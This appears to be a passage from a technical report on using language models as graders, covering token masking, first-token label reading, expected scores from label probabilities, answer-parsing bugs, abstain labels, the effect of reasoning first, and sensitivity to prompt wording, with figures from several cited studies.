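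| First token | Probability | After masking | Verdict if the model writes freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| "relevant" | 0.30 | 0.60 | relevant |
| "irrelevant" | 0.20 | 0.40 | irrelevant |
| "The" | 0.50 | 0 | irrelevant nine times in ten |

Masking gives "relevant" a probability of 0.60, but when the model replies freely, "irrelevant" is more likely, at 0.20 from immediate answers plus 0.50 × 0.9 from full sentences, or 0.65 in total. The results differ because the mask counts only the cases in which the model would have answered at once. Most of those answers are "relevant", while 90% of the full sentences end in "irrelevant". The two methods would agree if that share were below 60%.

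The probability outside the allowed labels is therefore worth recording whenever the provider reports it. If "relevant" has 0.58, "irrelevant" has 0.40 and everything else has 0.02, the remaining 0.02 could not change which label is more likely, however the model would have continued. But when half the probability is outside the allowed labels, as in the table, the masked label is weak evidence of what the model would have written.

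### Labels of more than one token

A label can also span several tokens, and then the mask applies at each step. For example, the labels might be "relevant" and "not relevant". Without the mask, the model gives the first token "relevant" a probability of 0.30 and "not" a probability of 0.20. After "not", it gives "relevant" a probability of 0.50, and the remaining 0.50 goes to other continuations, such as "sure" or "entirely".

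At the first step, masking rescales the probabilities of "relevant" and "not" from 0.30 and 0.20 to 0.60 and 0.40. At the second step, the mask allows only "relevant" after "not", so that token gets probability 1, including the share the model had given to "sure". The final probabilities are therefore 0.60 for "relevant" and 0.40 for "not relevant". Without the mask, the model gives the whole label "not relevant" a probability of 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10. Comparing whole labels gives 0.30 to 0.10, or 0.75 to 0.25 after rescaling.

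Both methods select "relevant" here, but a small change in the probabilities can make their results differ. If "not" had a probability of 0.35, masking would select "not relevant" (0.54), while the whole-label comparison would still select "relevant" (0.63).

The distortion is a general property of token-by-token masking. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) illustrates it with a model that writes three random binary digits, exactly one of which must be a 1. The strings 001, 010 and 100 should each have a probability of 1/3, but masking gives 100 a probability of 1/2, because the first digit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1 even though two valid strings start with 0 and only one starts with 1. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives a more extreme example with 17 valid strings, where masking raises the probability of one string from 1/17 to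 1/2.

Computing the right distribution means adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations, which *GrammarRL* (2026) calls generally impractical. It is easy for a judge with a handful of labels, because the software can compute the probability of each complete label, including the marker that ends the answer, and compare them. Using labels that are a single token each is even simpler. Whether a label is one token depends on the model's vocabulary. For example, "irrelevant" might be split into two tokens, and on a scale from 1 to 10, "10" may begin with the same token as "1". Digits from 0 to 3, or single letters, usually avoid the problem.

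### Do first tokens match written answers?

Example (a) is invented, but the mismatch it illustrates occurs in real models. Wang, Ma and colleagues gave six chat models multiple-choice questions. For each question, they recorded the option letter with the highest probability at the first token and the option the model chose in its written reply. They shuffled the options ten times and averaged the results.

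On questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, the answer read from the first token differed from the written answer in 51.4% of cases for Llama 2 7B, 35.3% for the 13B version and 13.2% for the 70B version. The rates for the three Mistral models were between 9.0% and 15.1%. These mismatches occurred even though the prompt asked for a single letter. Reading the first token also gave the weaker models lower scores. Llama 2 7B, for example, scored 34.9% by first token and 41.0% by written answer.

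On opinion questions, the mismatch between the first token and the written answer reached 66.2% for Llama 2 7B, partly because the model often refused to answer. Stricter instructions generally reduced the mismatch, but a sample answer in the prompt could increase it. When the sample ended in "Answer: C", the first token of Llama 2 70B favoured C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the model was instructed to start with a single letter. Its written answers were spread more evenly. Scored examples in a grading prompt could bias a one-token label in the same way.

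When Wang, Hu and colleagues shuffled the options or added typing errors to the questions in their follow-up, the written answers were also more stable than the first-token answers. The exception was Mistral 7B, whose first token and written answer agreed on 90% of the questions and were about equally stable. A user can therefore use the mismatch rate to judge whether reading only the first token is safe for a particular model.

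In *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) tried a simple fix. They began the model's reply with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" and let the model continue from there. The table shows how often the most probable next token was then a valid option on MMLU, without masking.

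| Model | No prefilled opening | Prefilled opening |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.5% | 99.3% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 85.9% | 97.0% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 27.6% | 61.9% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.7% | 41.2% |

The fix works almost completely for Llama, but Phi-4 still begins with something else more than half the time. When the researchers scored only the option letters, the opening raised average accuracy for all eight models tested, by 1.8 to 25.9 points. Adding "Please answer only with" and the list of options to the prompt gave smaller and less consistent gains.

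Prefilling an opening also affects the label. In the invented example, if prefilling "The passage is" had the same effect as the sentences the model starts by itself, "irrelevant" would have a probability of 0.90, compared with 0.40 under masking and 0.65 in free writing. It is therefore worth comparing a few hundred restricted labels with full written verdicts from the same model before relying on the restriction.

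Newer models follow instructions better than the older ones used in these experiments, but the problem still sometimes occurs. When Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, made a fact-checking judge answer with a single letter, the letter was not always the first token.

Some recent services generate no text. The OpenAI Decisions API, for example, takes a text and a question with fixed options and returns a probability for each option. *System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the API with its underlying model, GPT-6 Luna, when the model wrote out the option probabilities as text. On tasks that involved judging other models' output, accuracy was nearly equal, at 67.3% for the API and 67.1% for the written answers. On a group of subjective judgments, accuracy was 38.3% for the API and 69.0% for the written answers. The gap was much smaller in most other groups, so the accuracy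 lost by restricting the interface depends heavily on the task, and results from one kind of judging may not carry over to essays or search passages.

### Do format constraints lower accuracy?

Tam and colleagues started a dispute over whether restricting the format makes a model's answers worse. They compared free text with several ways of getting JSON, a format that puts each part of an answer in a named field. One of these ways was "JSON mode", a provider setting that guarantees valid JSON.

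The worst losses came on reasoning tasks. In one, the model had to join the last letters of several names. GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 56.7% of the time in free text and 1.8% in JSON mode. The drop came from the order of the fields. Every JSON-mode reply put the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so the model produced its answer before any reasoning.

On classification tasks, by contrast, JSON mode beat free text in nine of the twelve combinations of three models and four tasks. The largest gain was for Gemini 1.5 Flash, whose accuracy at choosing a diagnosis from 49 diseases rose from 41.6% to 84.9%. Tam and colleagues suggest that JSON mode helped by limiting the possible answers, but this is only a guess, since valid JSON can still contain any string as its answer. Classification is closer to grading than the letter puzzles are, although the models again gave a reason as well as a label.

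In *Constrained Decoding* (October 2026), Nguyen, Silva and colleagues argued that earlier work had misidentified the cause of its results. Many comparisons had changed both the prompt, by asking for JSON, and the decoder, by masking. They kept the prompt and expected format fixed and switched only the masking on or off. Across models with 1.7 to 27 billion parameters, accuracy was almost always at least as high with masking.

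They also found a large gap between formats when both used masking. Llama 3 8B solved 2.0% of the letter puzzles when it reasoned inside a JSON field, and 71.0% when it reasoned in free text and then gave the answer in JSON. This supports their view that the requested format causes most of the loss in accuracy. The warning from Tam and colleagues therefore still matters to someone building a judge, because people who switch on a schema usually change the prompt to match.

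#### Testing the proof

Nguyen and colleagues also offer a proof that masking can't hurt. Let $Y^*$ be the correct answer, written as a particular sequence of $T$ tokens. At each step $t$ along that sequence, let $Z_t$ be the total probability of the allowed tokens. Masking divides by $Z_t$ at every step, so the probability of the correct answer becomes

$$P_C(Y^*) = \frac{P(Y^*)}{Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_T} \geq P(Y^*)$$

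Each $Z_t$ is at most 1, so dividing by it can't make the result smaller. The algebra is correct if the mask allows the correct answer. The weak point is the baseline, $P(Y^*)$, which is the chance of producing that exact sequence. According to a footnote, a correct answer in a form that can't be extracted counts as incorrect.

Example (a) shows how much depends on this:

| Correct label | Chance of the exact label, no mask | Chance with the mask | Chance that a free reply, read in full, is correct |
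|---|---|---|---|
| "relevant" | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| "irrelevant" | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.65 |

The proof compares the first two columns of numbers, and masking does better in both rows. It would do better for any allowed label, including the wrong one, because the unmasked baseline discards every reply that starts with "The". The last column shows what a person would get by reading the full replies. By that standard, masking helps when the passage is relevant and hurts when it isn't. The proof therefore shows that masking produces more usable labels, but not that it leaves the model's judgments unchanged.

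The strict counting also affects the experiments. On the school maths problems in JSON format, Gemma 2 9B scored 0% without masking, when only 0.2% of its replies parsed, and 86.7% with it. The researchers count JSON inside a code block as a failure, for example, though they admit that many systems accept it. When a second model extracted the answers from free text, masking that second step added only 0.6 to 3.1 points on the same problems. Part of this gain came from tidying numbers, such as turning "28.00" into "28" to match the reference.

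The proof also treats the model's reasoning as fixed and masks only the text after it. In the main experiments, the models wrote out their reasoning first, so the answer was usually settled before the mask took effect. A judge that must begin with its label has not yet written any reasoning, and the mask may prevent it from starting an explanation that would have changed the label.

The main tasks were maths problems and letter puzzles, not grading. The closest to grading was a small test in which four models labelled film reviews "Positive" or "Negative". Masking made little difference, presumably because the models already answered in the required form. Accuracy stayed the same for three of them and rose from 94.6% to 94.8% for the fourth. When the prompt stayed the same but the mask allowed only substitutes such as "Favorable" and "Disappointing", accuracy fell by between 5.6 and 9.2 points.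 The labels in the mask should therefore exactly match those in the prompt, including details such as capital letters.

### What a forced choice hides

A masked judge returns a label even when no label makes sense. Refusals are the best-documented case. Wang, Hu and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B refused all 895 MMLU questions about moral scenarios, but the first-token method still produced an A, B, C or D for each. A judge might also refuse to grade a pupil's essay about violence, and masking would replace the refusal with a band. Refusals are probably rarer now. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to check one of the 285 claims Xu gave it and answered another with only the word "None".

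Restricting the answer to one label makes empty input easier to overlook. If a software fault leaves the essay slot blank, a model writing freely would probably reply that the essay is missing, but a judge restricted to the numbers 1 to 6 has to return a score. The safest fix is to use a few lines of code to check that the essay is present and hasn't been cut off before it reaches the judge.

Sometimes the judge can't know the right label even when the text is complete. For the query "jaguar top speed", a passage about the car is useless to someone who wants to know about the animal. A judge that has only the query to go on must guess which one the person meant, and if it answers "relevant", that label looks the same as one based on clear evidence.

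### Offering an abstain or mixed label

Adding a label such as "cannot tell" lets the model abstain, but it can also change how the model assigns the ordinary labels. Wang, Hu and colleagues added three options to the MMLU questions: "Refuse", "I do not know" and "No correct answer". Each question already had a correct answer among its original four options, so a stable model should mostly ignore the new ones. For the Llama 2 and Gemma models, many first-token answers changed, in the worst case on nearly 70% of the questions. Only some of the changed answers went to the new options, which received at most 14.2% of all responses. An agreement figure measured without an abstain label therefore no longer applies once one is added.

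More recent models instead use such labels too rarely. Xu studied judges that read a claim with evidence and returned "supports", "refutes", "conflicting" or "not enough evidence". One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia. The evidence refuted it for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. The data set's label was "conflicting", but a panel of three judges returned "refutes" with an average stated confidence of 0.96.

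When the "conflicting" label was missing, that panel picked a side on 88.7% of the 150 conflicting claims. With the label and a detailed description of when to use it, the share fell to 18.7%. Xu also tested four newer judges one at a time. They picked a side on 59% to 64% of the conflicting claims when the prompt only named the four labels, and on 21% to 48% when it included the detailed description, which had three worked examples. So an extra label needs its own definition in the prompt, just as the grades do.

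The judges often seemed able to detect the conflict. Xu asked them, in a separate call that left out the verdict, whether the evidence conflicted. GPT-5.6 Terra answered yes for 29 of the 44 conflicting claims on which it had given a one-sided verdict, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so for 28 of 45. The separate call worked less well for the other two judges, which often missed conflicts they had reported in their verdicts. For a relevance judge, a second call to check only whether the query has several plausible meanings might be more useful than another label, but this needs testing.

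Making a judge more cautious can make it less accurate on one-sided claims. When Xu had the panel return "conflicting" if any one member chose it, the panel picked a side on only 10% of the conflicting claims, but its accuracy on one-sided claims fell from 78% to 67%. All these rates depend on the data set's labels, which no one rechecked for the study. Fact-checking is also a rough stand-in for grading.

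An abstain label also complicates the comparison with people. It doesn't belong in the middle of an ordered scale, because "cannot tell" is not a grade between 1 and 2. Leaving abstentions out can inflate the judge's agreement rate. Suppose a judge agrees with the human on 79 of 100 passages. Given the option to abstain, it does so on 20, including 9 on which it would have agreed with the human. It now agrees on 70 of the remaining 80, or 87.5%, although its labels are no better than before and someone still has to label the other 20. If the scoring software treats missing labels as not relevant, as it does for documents outside a TREC pool, it will silently count every "cannot tell" as not relevant.

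## Reading a score from the label probabilities, and the effect of reasoning first

A judge may return "3" whether it gave that label a probability of 0.99 or only 0.40. The label probabilities distinguish these cases, and the model already computes them, so reading them takes no extra computation where the provider reports them.

### From probabilities to a score

For a judge with two labels, the usual score is the positive label's share of the probability:

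$$s = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}$$

Dividing by the sum of the label probabilities removes the probability assigned to other tokens, as masking does. If "yes" has probability 0.58 and "no" has 0.40, the score is 0.58/0.98, or 0.59. Such scores can rank passages that all get the label "yes". *ReGround* (2026) uses them to rank paragraphs, sections and captions by whether they help address a reviewer's comment, and *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses them to grade the actions of AI agents. Ranking depends only on the order of the scores, but a cut-off is harder to justify because 0.5 may not be the right place to separate relevant from irrelevant passages.

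For numeric labels, the equivalent is the expected score, the average of the labels weighted by their probabilities:

$$E = \frac{\sum_k k\,P(k)}{\sum_k P(k)}$$

Suppose a judge grades two essays from 1 to 6:

| | Band 2 | Band 3 | Band 4 | Label | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay A | 0 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 3 | 3.45 |
| Essay B | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 | 3 | 2.55 |

Both essays get a 3, although A was close to a 4 and B was close to a 2. Their expected scores differ by 0.9, almost a whole band. Rounding would make both a 3 again, so expected scores only help where a decimal is acceptable, as in a ranking or a class average.

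Some published formulas leave out the division, including those in *Zero-shot Large Language Models for Automatic Readability Assessment* (2026) and *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026). This has little effect if the probabilities of the numeric labels add up to nearly 1. If they add up to only 0.90, every score comes out 10% too low, and essay A's score drops from 3.45 to about 3.1.

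An expected score also treats the bands as evenly spaced, as QWK does. It can't reach 6 unless band 6 has all the probability, so it tends to lower the scores of the best essays and raise those of the worst. It also doesn't show how widely the probability is spread across bands. An essay with 0.5 on band 2 and 0.5 on band 4 gets a 3.0, the same as an essay with all its probability on band 3. Recording the standard deviation distinguishes them, since it is 1 for the first essay and 0 for the second.

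### Does the expected score agree better with people?

The fullest test, *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025), used chat responses. It compared the expected score with the most likely label for four judges: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Prometheus 2 7B, a small model built for evaluation. The judges were tested on RewardBench, which has 2,985 prompts covering chat, safety, maths and code, each with a better and a worse response, and on the 1,132 MT-Bench comparisons where the human judges unanimously preferred one response.

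In the pointwise test, the judge scored each response separately from 1 to 9. It earned a full point if the better response scored higher and half a point for a tie. The researchers also tried two pairwise formats, and ran all the formats with and without a short explanation before the score. The expected score was more accurate in 92 of the resulting 120 cases. The table gives pointwise accuracy on RewardBench, in per cent.

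| Judge | Most likely label, reasoning first | Most likely label, no reasoning | Expected score, reasoning first | Expected score, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1 | 84.0 | 87.4 | 88.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6 | 72.2 | 72.7 | 79.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.4 | 62.7 | 63.8 | 72.1 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 64.3 | 66.0 | 64.6 | 75.2 |

Nearly all of the gain comes from breaking ties. Without reasoning, the most likely labels tied on 17% of the pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama. On those pairs, the expected score was higher for the better response 72% and 69% of the time. Since a tie counts as half a point, breaking the ties should add about 3.7 points for GPT-4o and 6.7 for Llama, close to the 4.0 and 7.1 in the table. So the expected score rarely reverses the order of two texts when their labels differ.

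Asking for finer labels did not have the same effect. On a scale from 1 to 99, GPT-4o's most likely labels still tied on 20% of the pairs, and their accuracy fell to 81.7%. Users who need a whole number can round the expected score. On RewardBench, the rounded score was slightly more accurate than the most likely label, at 85.2% for GPT-4o and 75.0% for Llama, but on MT-Bench it was no more accurate for GPT-4o.

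The study uses preferences between chat responses, so it tests whether the better of two texts scores higher, not whether a score matches a human grade. A judge that scored every text two points too high could still get every comparison right. The judges date from 2024 or earlier, and GPT-4o, the strongest, gained less than the others because it was already accurate. Wang, Zhang and Choi cite earlier studies in which the expected score also worked better for rating summaries and dialogue.

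There is less evidence for essays and search passages. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026) uses expected scores from 0 to 9 for several aspects of second-language essays, with GPT-4.1 and two open models. It shows that the method is practical for essays, but not that it beats the plain label. Anyone with human labels can compare the two methods using one set of calls, which supplies both the label and the expected score.

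### Errors in reading the probabilities

A model's vocabulary usually contains several tokens for the same label, such as "yes", "Yes" and versions with a leading space. Suppose "relevant" has a probability of 0.30, "Relevant" 0.25 and "irrelevant" 0.40. Software that looks up only the lower-case spellings computes a relevance score of 0.30/0.70, or 0.43, which makes the passage look irrelevant. Adding the probabilities of "relevant" and "Relevant" first gives 0.55/0.95, or 0.58.

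A rule for collecting spelling variants of a label can also match too many tokens. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, had models check maths answers with YES or NO and added up the probabilities of all spellings of each label. In the vocabulary of Gemma 3, 765 tokens matched a simple rule for words beginning with "no", including "November". Switching to exact matching changed the chance that a correct answer would outscore an incorrect one by at most 0.0011, presumably because the model gave the unrelated tokens almost no probability.

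Many providers report only the most probable tokens at each position, often 20. This limit also made almost no difference for the YES and NO labels, which were both missing from the top 20 in at most 7 of 4,883 records. Labels are more likely to be missing on long scales, since a scale from 0 to 100 has 101 labels and at most 20 can be in the top 20. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026), which studies judges that also read images, gives a missing rating a probability of 0.00001.

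If the provider reports no probabilities, repeated sampling can estimate them. Twenty random answers for essay A would contain about eleven 3s and nine 4s, and their average would have a standard error of about 0.11. This works only if the model draws its answers at random, because a judge that always returns its most probable label would answer 3 all twenty times. Another option is a "decision model", such as the one behind OpenAI's Decisions API. Liu and colleagues found that two such models judged agents' actions more accurately than their base models did when given the same question, and cost 28% to 43% less per score.

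#### Numbers split into digits

An expected score computed from one token's probabilities is correct only if every possible score is a single token. According to *AI-rithmetic* (2026), GPT-5 groups up to three digits into one token, so "85" is a single token, while Gemma 3 makes each digit its own token, so the first token of "85" is "8".

Reading only that first digit could reverse a verdict. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) used a version of Qwen2.5 72B to rate answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. With thresholds like these, software that read an alignment score of 85 as 8 could count a good answer as misaligned. The error would trigger no warning, because 8 is also a valid score.

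Averaging makes it harder to notice that software is reading only the first digit of a score. If a judge on a 1 to 10 scale gives 10 a probability of 0.6 and 9 a probability of 0.4, the expected score is 9.6. Software that reads only the first digit treats the 10 as a 1 and computes 4.2, which looks like an ordinary score. On scales that go past 9, the software has to multiply the probabilities of successive digits and include the probability that the number ends after the first digit.

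#### Finding the score in a longer reply

When the judge writes an explanation first, the software must find the score in the reply before it can read any probabilities. It can pick up the wrong digit, such as the one in "Step 2". *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* looks first for a digit after "Score:", then for one near the words "score" or "rating", and finally scans backwards from the end of the reply. A manual check of 300 replies found no errors.

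Some replies contain no usable score. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) lists verbal grades such as "Score: high", numbers off the scale, ranges such as "7–8" and explanations cut off by the length limit before the score. How these replies are handled can bias the results. Wang, Zhang and Choi gave them the minimum score of 1, which turns a formatting failure into a bad grade. Benescu and de Jong (2026), in *Why Large Language Models can Secretly Outperform Embedding Similarity in Information Retrieval*, instead discarded every reply that was not just a number from 0 to 3. They had to discard Claude Sonnet 4.5's replies for 7,473 of 9,260 pairs of query and passage, so they dropped the model from the comparison. They also dropped Llama 3.2 1B, although one of its rejected replies ended with "Score: 1", which a less strict parser would have accepted.

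Counting the labels can expose a broken parser. In the first run of *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a judge appeared to return "CORRECT" 190 times and "INCORRECT" never, giving a very small model 100% accuracy on trivia questions. The parser had counted every "INCORRECT" as "CORRECT" because the longer word contains the shorter one. A relevance judge that never seems to answer "irrelevant" may have the same bug, since "irrelevant" contains "relevant".

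Reading a verdict from the first token, even when the judge would have begun with something else, produces errors that are harder to see. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) studied judges that compare two responses. Three Qwen3 judges began with something other than a verdict on 12% to 49% of the pairs, compared with under 3% for Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5-mini. On the 924 pairs where this happened, swapping the two responses changed the winner 89.7% of the time when the verdict was forced from the first token, and 47.5% of the time when the judges wrote their answers out. Yet accuracy changed by less than one point in seven of ten conditions, so checking accuracy alone would probably miss the problem. Measuring how often a judge starts with a verdict is easy and needs no human labels.

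#### Scores crowded near 0 and 1

Even correctly read probabilities can bunch at the ends of the scale. In Gulati and Wunder, between 68% and 96% of the scores were within 0.02 of 0 or 1. Small differences between scores still mattered for ranking. At most two answers were tied at the cut-off for sending the lowest-scoring 5% to a human reviewer, and rounding the scores to two decimals would have created far more ties.

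Label probabilities also leave out some of what the model has computed. Gulati and Wunder trained a small classifier on the model's internal activity at the point where it gave its verdict. When reviewers could check only 5% of the answers, the classifier caught more errors than the YES score in all six combinations of model and data set, with a median gain of 7.4 percentage points. But it needs access to the model's internals and labelled answers, and it did worse when they moved it to a different data set and setup.

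### Why reasoning pushes the label's probability towards 1

A judge can be prompted or trained to write out its reasoning before it gives a label. In Wang, Zhang and Choi, reasoning first made the score distributions much narrower. On RewardBench, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's pointwise scores fell from 0.82 to 0.31 points on the 1 to 9 scale, and that of Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 0.81 to 0.48.

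The cause is that the model reads its own reasoning before it writes the label. If $r$ is one possible piece of reasoning, the overall probability of a label is

$$P(\text{label} \mid \text{essay}) = \sum_r P(r \mid \text{essay})\; P(\text{label} \mid \text{essay}, r)$$

but a single run shows only the last factor, for the one $r$ that the model happened to write. Suppose that for essay A, 55% of the possible explanations conclude that the evidence is thin, which means band 3, and 45% conclude that the argument is adequate, which means band 4. Once the explanation has reached its conclusion, the matching band has a probability of 0.98 and the other band has 0.02. A single run then gives an expected score of either 3.02 or 3.98. Only the average over many runs comes back to 3.45.

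The 0.98 therefore measures how well the label fits the explanation just written. It is weak evidence that a second explanation would reach the same conclusion, or that the label is right. Sampling several explanations and averaging their scores restores the spread, but takes several times as much computation. A judge that answers without explaining first has its own distribution over labels, which may differ from the average over explanations.

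This helps explain the pattern in the RewardBench table. Leaving out the reasoning raised pointwise accuracy by an average of 6.5 points for the expected score but only 1.4 points for the most likely label. GPT-4o's most likely label was slightly better with reasoning. Reasoning also helped most of the small judges pick the better of two responses shown together. On MT-Bench, Prometheus's verdict in this format, when computed as an expected value, was right 75.4% of the time with reasoning and 33.4% without. The case against reasoning first is therefore strongest for pointwise judging with expected scores. Wang, Zhang and Choi tried only one reasoning prompt per format, and none of their judges was trained to reason at length.

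### GPT-5.1 with and without reasoning on search passages

Benescu and de Jong tested a newer model on relevance. They gave GPT-5.1 the queries and passages of the 2019 Deep Learning track, with definitions of the grades 0 to 3 and one example for each. They then changed the setting that controls how much the model reasons before answering. The average grades were:

| Grader | Mean relevance grade |
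|---|---|
| Human assessors | 0.79 |
| GPT-5.1 without reasoning | 1.03 |
| GPT-5.1 with reasoning | 1.23 |

Reasoning moved the labels further from the human ones, and the smaller model gpt-oss-20b showed a similar pattern. Reasoning also doubled the number of passages that GPT-5.1 graded 3 and the assessors had graded 0, to 94. Benescu and de Jong read these passages and judged the model wrong about only five. They attributed the other 89 to assessors missing relevant passages that didn't closely resemble the query. For example, on a query about the difference between a McDouble and a double cheeseburger, the assessor gave a 0 to a passage that begins "One slice of cheese instead of two", which is the correct answer.

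Some of the 89 cases are much less convincing. For the query "example of monotonic function", one passage says that a proportion grew "steadily and monotonically" from one election to the next. It uses the word but hardly deserves the top grade from someone who wants to learn about functions. For a query on the life cycle of a flea, another passage says that adults live 7 to 10 days and lay eggs on moist soil, which sounds more like a fungus gnat. Many passages are fragments that start with "it" or "they", so an assessor may have had good reason to doubt that these passages were about the right subject.

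The audit also had a weak design. Benescu and de Jong made the decisions themselves, and they chose cases where the model's grade was much higher than the assessor's. A fairer check would give independent assessors a mix of agreements and disagreements in both directions, without showing them who gave which grade. Benescu and de Jong say their results don't settle the matter, and suggest having trained annotators compare the two sets of labels.

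Even if the assessors were wrong in all 94 cases, that would explain very little of the 0.44 gap between the human mean and the model's mean with reasoning. Raising 94 grades from 0 to 3 adds 282 points, or about 0.03 per pair over some 9,260 pairs. In much of the disagreement, the model gave a 1 where the assessor gave a 0, and the audit did not cover those passages. More than half of the gap (0.24) was already there without reasoning.

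The effect of the shift depends on the measure. Grading a passage 1 instead of 0 affects nDCG, but not measures that use binary relevance labels, because both grades count as irrelevant there. The study didn't test whether reasoning changes the order in which GPT-5.1 ranks passages, because its ranking experiment used the model without reasoning.

Reasoning also costs more. Benescu and de Jong quote GPT-5.1 prices of USD 1.25 per million input tokens and USD 10 per million output tokens. At those prices, an 800-token prompt with a one-token answer costs about a tenth of a cent, and adding 500 tokens of reasoning makes the call about six times as expensive.

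### Explaining after the score, and the case of essays

A prompt can also ask for the score first and the explanation second. The explanation then can't improve the score, which the model has already given. Any change in the score has to come from the wording of the prompt, since asking for an explanation may affect how the model grades. The first token's label probabilities can still give an expected score, calculated the same way as for a bare label.

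The explanation is less informative in this order. Wang, Zhang and Choi point out that the model writes it to fit the score already given, so the explanation doesn't reflect the other scores the model might have chosen. For essay A, the explanation would justify the 3 without showing that a 4 was almost as likely. They suggest generating one explanation for each plausible score, which would let a teacher compare the cases for a 3 and a 4.

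There seems to be no comparison of direct and reasoned scores for essays as clear as the one for GPT-5.1 on relevance. Reasoning might help more with essays, because the judge has to weigh several rubric criteria across a long text. It might also raise or lower the grades overall, as it raised the relevance grades. Grading the same human-scored essays with and without reasoning, and comparing mean scores as well as QWK, would show which effect is larger.

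## Sensitivity to wording, scale and position

Rewriting an instruction, reversing a rubric or swapping two passages doesn't change how good any text is, so an ideal judge would return the same labels. Language models often return different ones, and how often depends on the change and the model.

### Rewording the instructions

In *A Human-AI Comparative Analysis of Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Relevance Judgment*, Arabzadeh and Clarke (2025) asked 15 people with publications in search research and 15 LLMs to write relevance prompts from the same guidelines. Each wrote one prompt for binary labels, one for grades from 0 to 3 and one for choosing the better of two passages. The researchers dropped the prompts of three people and three LLMs as unusable, leaving 72 prompts. Three judges then used these prompts on passages from the 2020 and 2021 Deep Learning tracks. The table shows mean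 agreement with the human labels, followed by variance across prompts. Agreement is Cohen's kappa for the first two tasks and the share of correctly ordered pairs for the third.

| Judge | Prompts written by | Binary | Graded | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | LLMs | 0.434 (0.003) | 0.215 (0.001) | 0.849 (0.000) |
| GPT-4o | people | 0.270 (0.098) | 0.215 (0.001) | 0.578 (0.139) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | LLMs | 0.303 (0.010) | 0.033 (0.002) | 0.439 (0.066) |
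| Llama 3.2 3B | people | 0.167 (0.041) | 0.102 (0.003) | 0.330 (0.073) |
| Mistral 7B | LLMs | 0.405 (0.001) | 0.008 (0.004) | 0.574 (0.014) |
| Mistral 7B | people | 0.243 (0.051) | 0.004 (0.005) | 0.442 (0.073) |

Arabzadeh and Clarke conclude that graded judging is the most sensitive to the prompt, but most of their variances are lower for grades than for binary labels. With GPT-4o and human-written prompts, the variance is 0.098 for binary labels and 0.001 for grades. Grades vary more only when Mistral is used with LLM-written prompts.

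Part of the mismatch may come from how poorly the two small models graded. Mistral's graded kappas average less than 0.01, so its labels were close to chance with almost any prompt, and kappa had little room to vary. Even a small spread is large relative to such a small mean, and by that relative measure, grades are more sensitive than binary labels for both small models when LLMs wrote the prompts. But poor grading by the small models can't explain the result for GPT-4o with human-written prompts, where the binary kappas have a standard deviation of 0.31 around a mean of 0.27.

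A spread that wide suggests a few prompts failed outright. If all the kappas had been between 0 and 0.5, a mean of 0.27 would limit the variance to about 0.06 or 0.07. So some prompts must have scored well above 0.5, which is unlikely on this data, or below 0, which means their labels tended to be the opposite of the assessors'. Ten prompts with a kappa of 0.43 and two with −0.43 would give a mean of 0.29 and a variance of 0.10, close to the published figures. Reversed labels could come from a prompt that mixed up 0 and 1 or from an error in reading the replies. Arabzadeh and Clarke mention that some prompts produced wordy answers that needed cleaning. This is only a conjecture, but someone could check it using the prompts and data they released.

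If this is right, the variances combine two risks. A prompt can fail outright, which a test on a few dozen labelled passages should reveal, or it can work but still shift some labels. For GPT-4o, the LLM-written prompts give a better idea of the second risk, because their standard deviation is only about 0.05 for binary labels and 0.03 for grades. UMBRELA's prompt, included in the study for comparison, was among the best for graded labels with all three judges.

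#### Newer models

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The models rated the sentiment of 501 sentences and the toxicity of 521 others. The researchers combined each model with three levels of prompt detail and four scales, converted all the scores to a 1 to 7 scale and compared them with average human ratings. The table shows how much a judge's average error changed, in points on the 1 to 7 scale, when the researchers changed only one choice.

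| What changed | Sentiment | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt detail | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Scale | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| Model | 0.08 | 0.15 |

These shifts are small on a seven-point scale, though the more detailed prompts also contained examples and scoring rules, so the first row reflects more than changes in wording. Prompt and scale had a larger effect on which model looked best. For toxicity, GLM-5.3 agreed most closely with people in four of the twelve combinations of prompt and scale, but came ninth out of ten in two others. A team that picks its judge with one prompt and then rewrites the prompt may no longer have the best judge.

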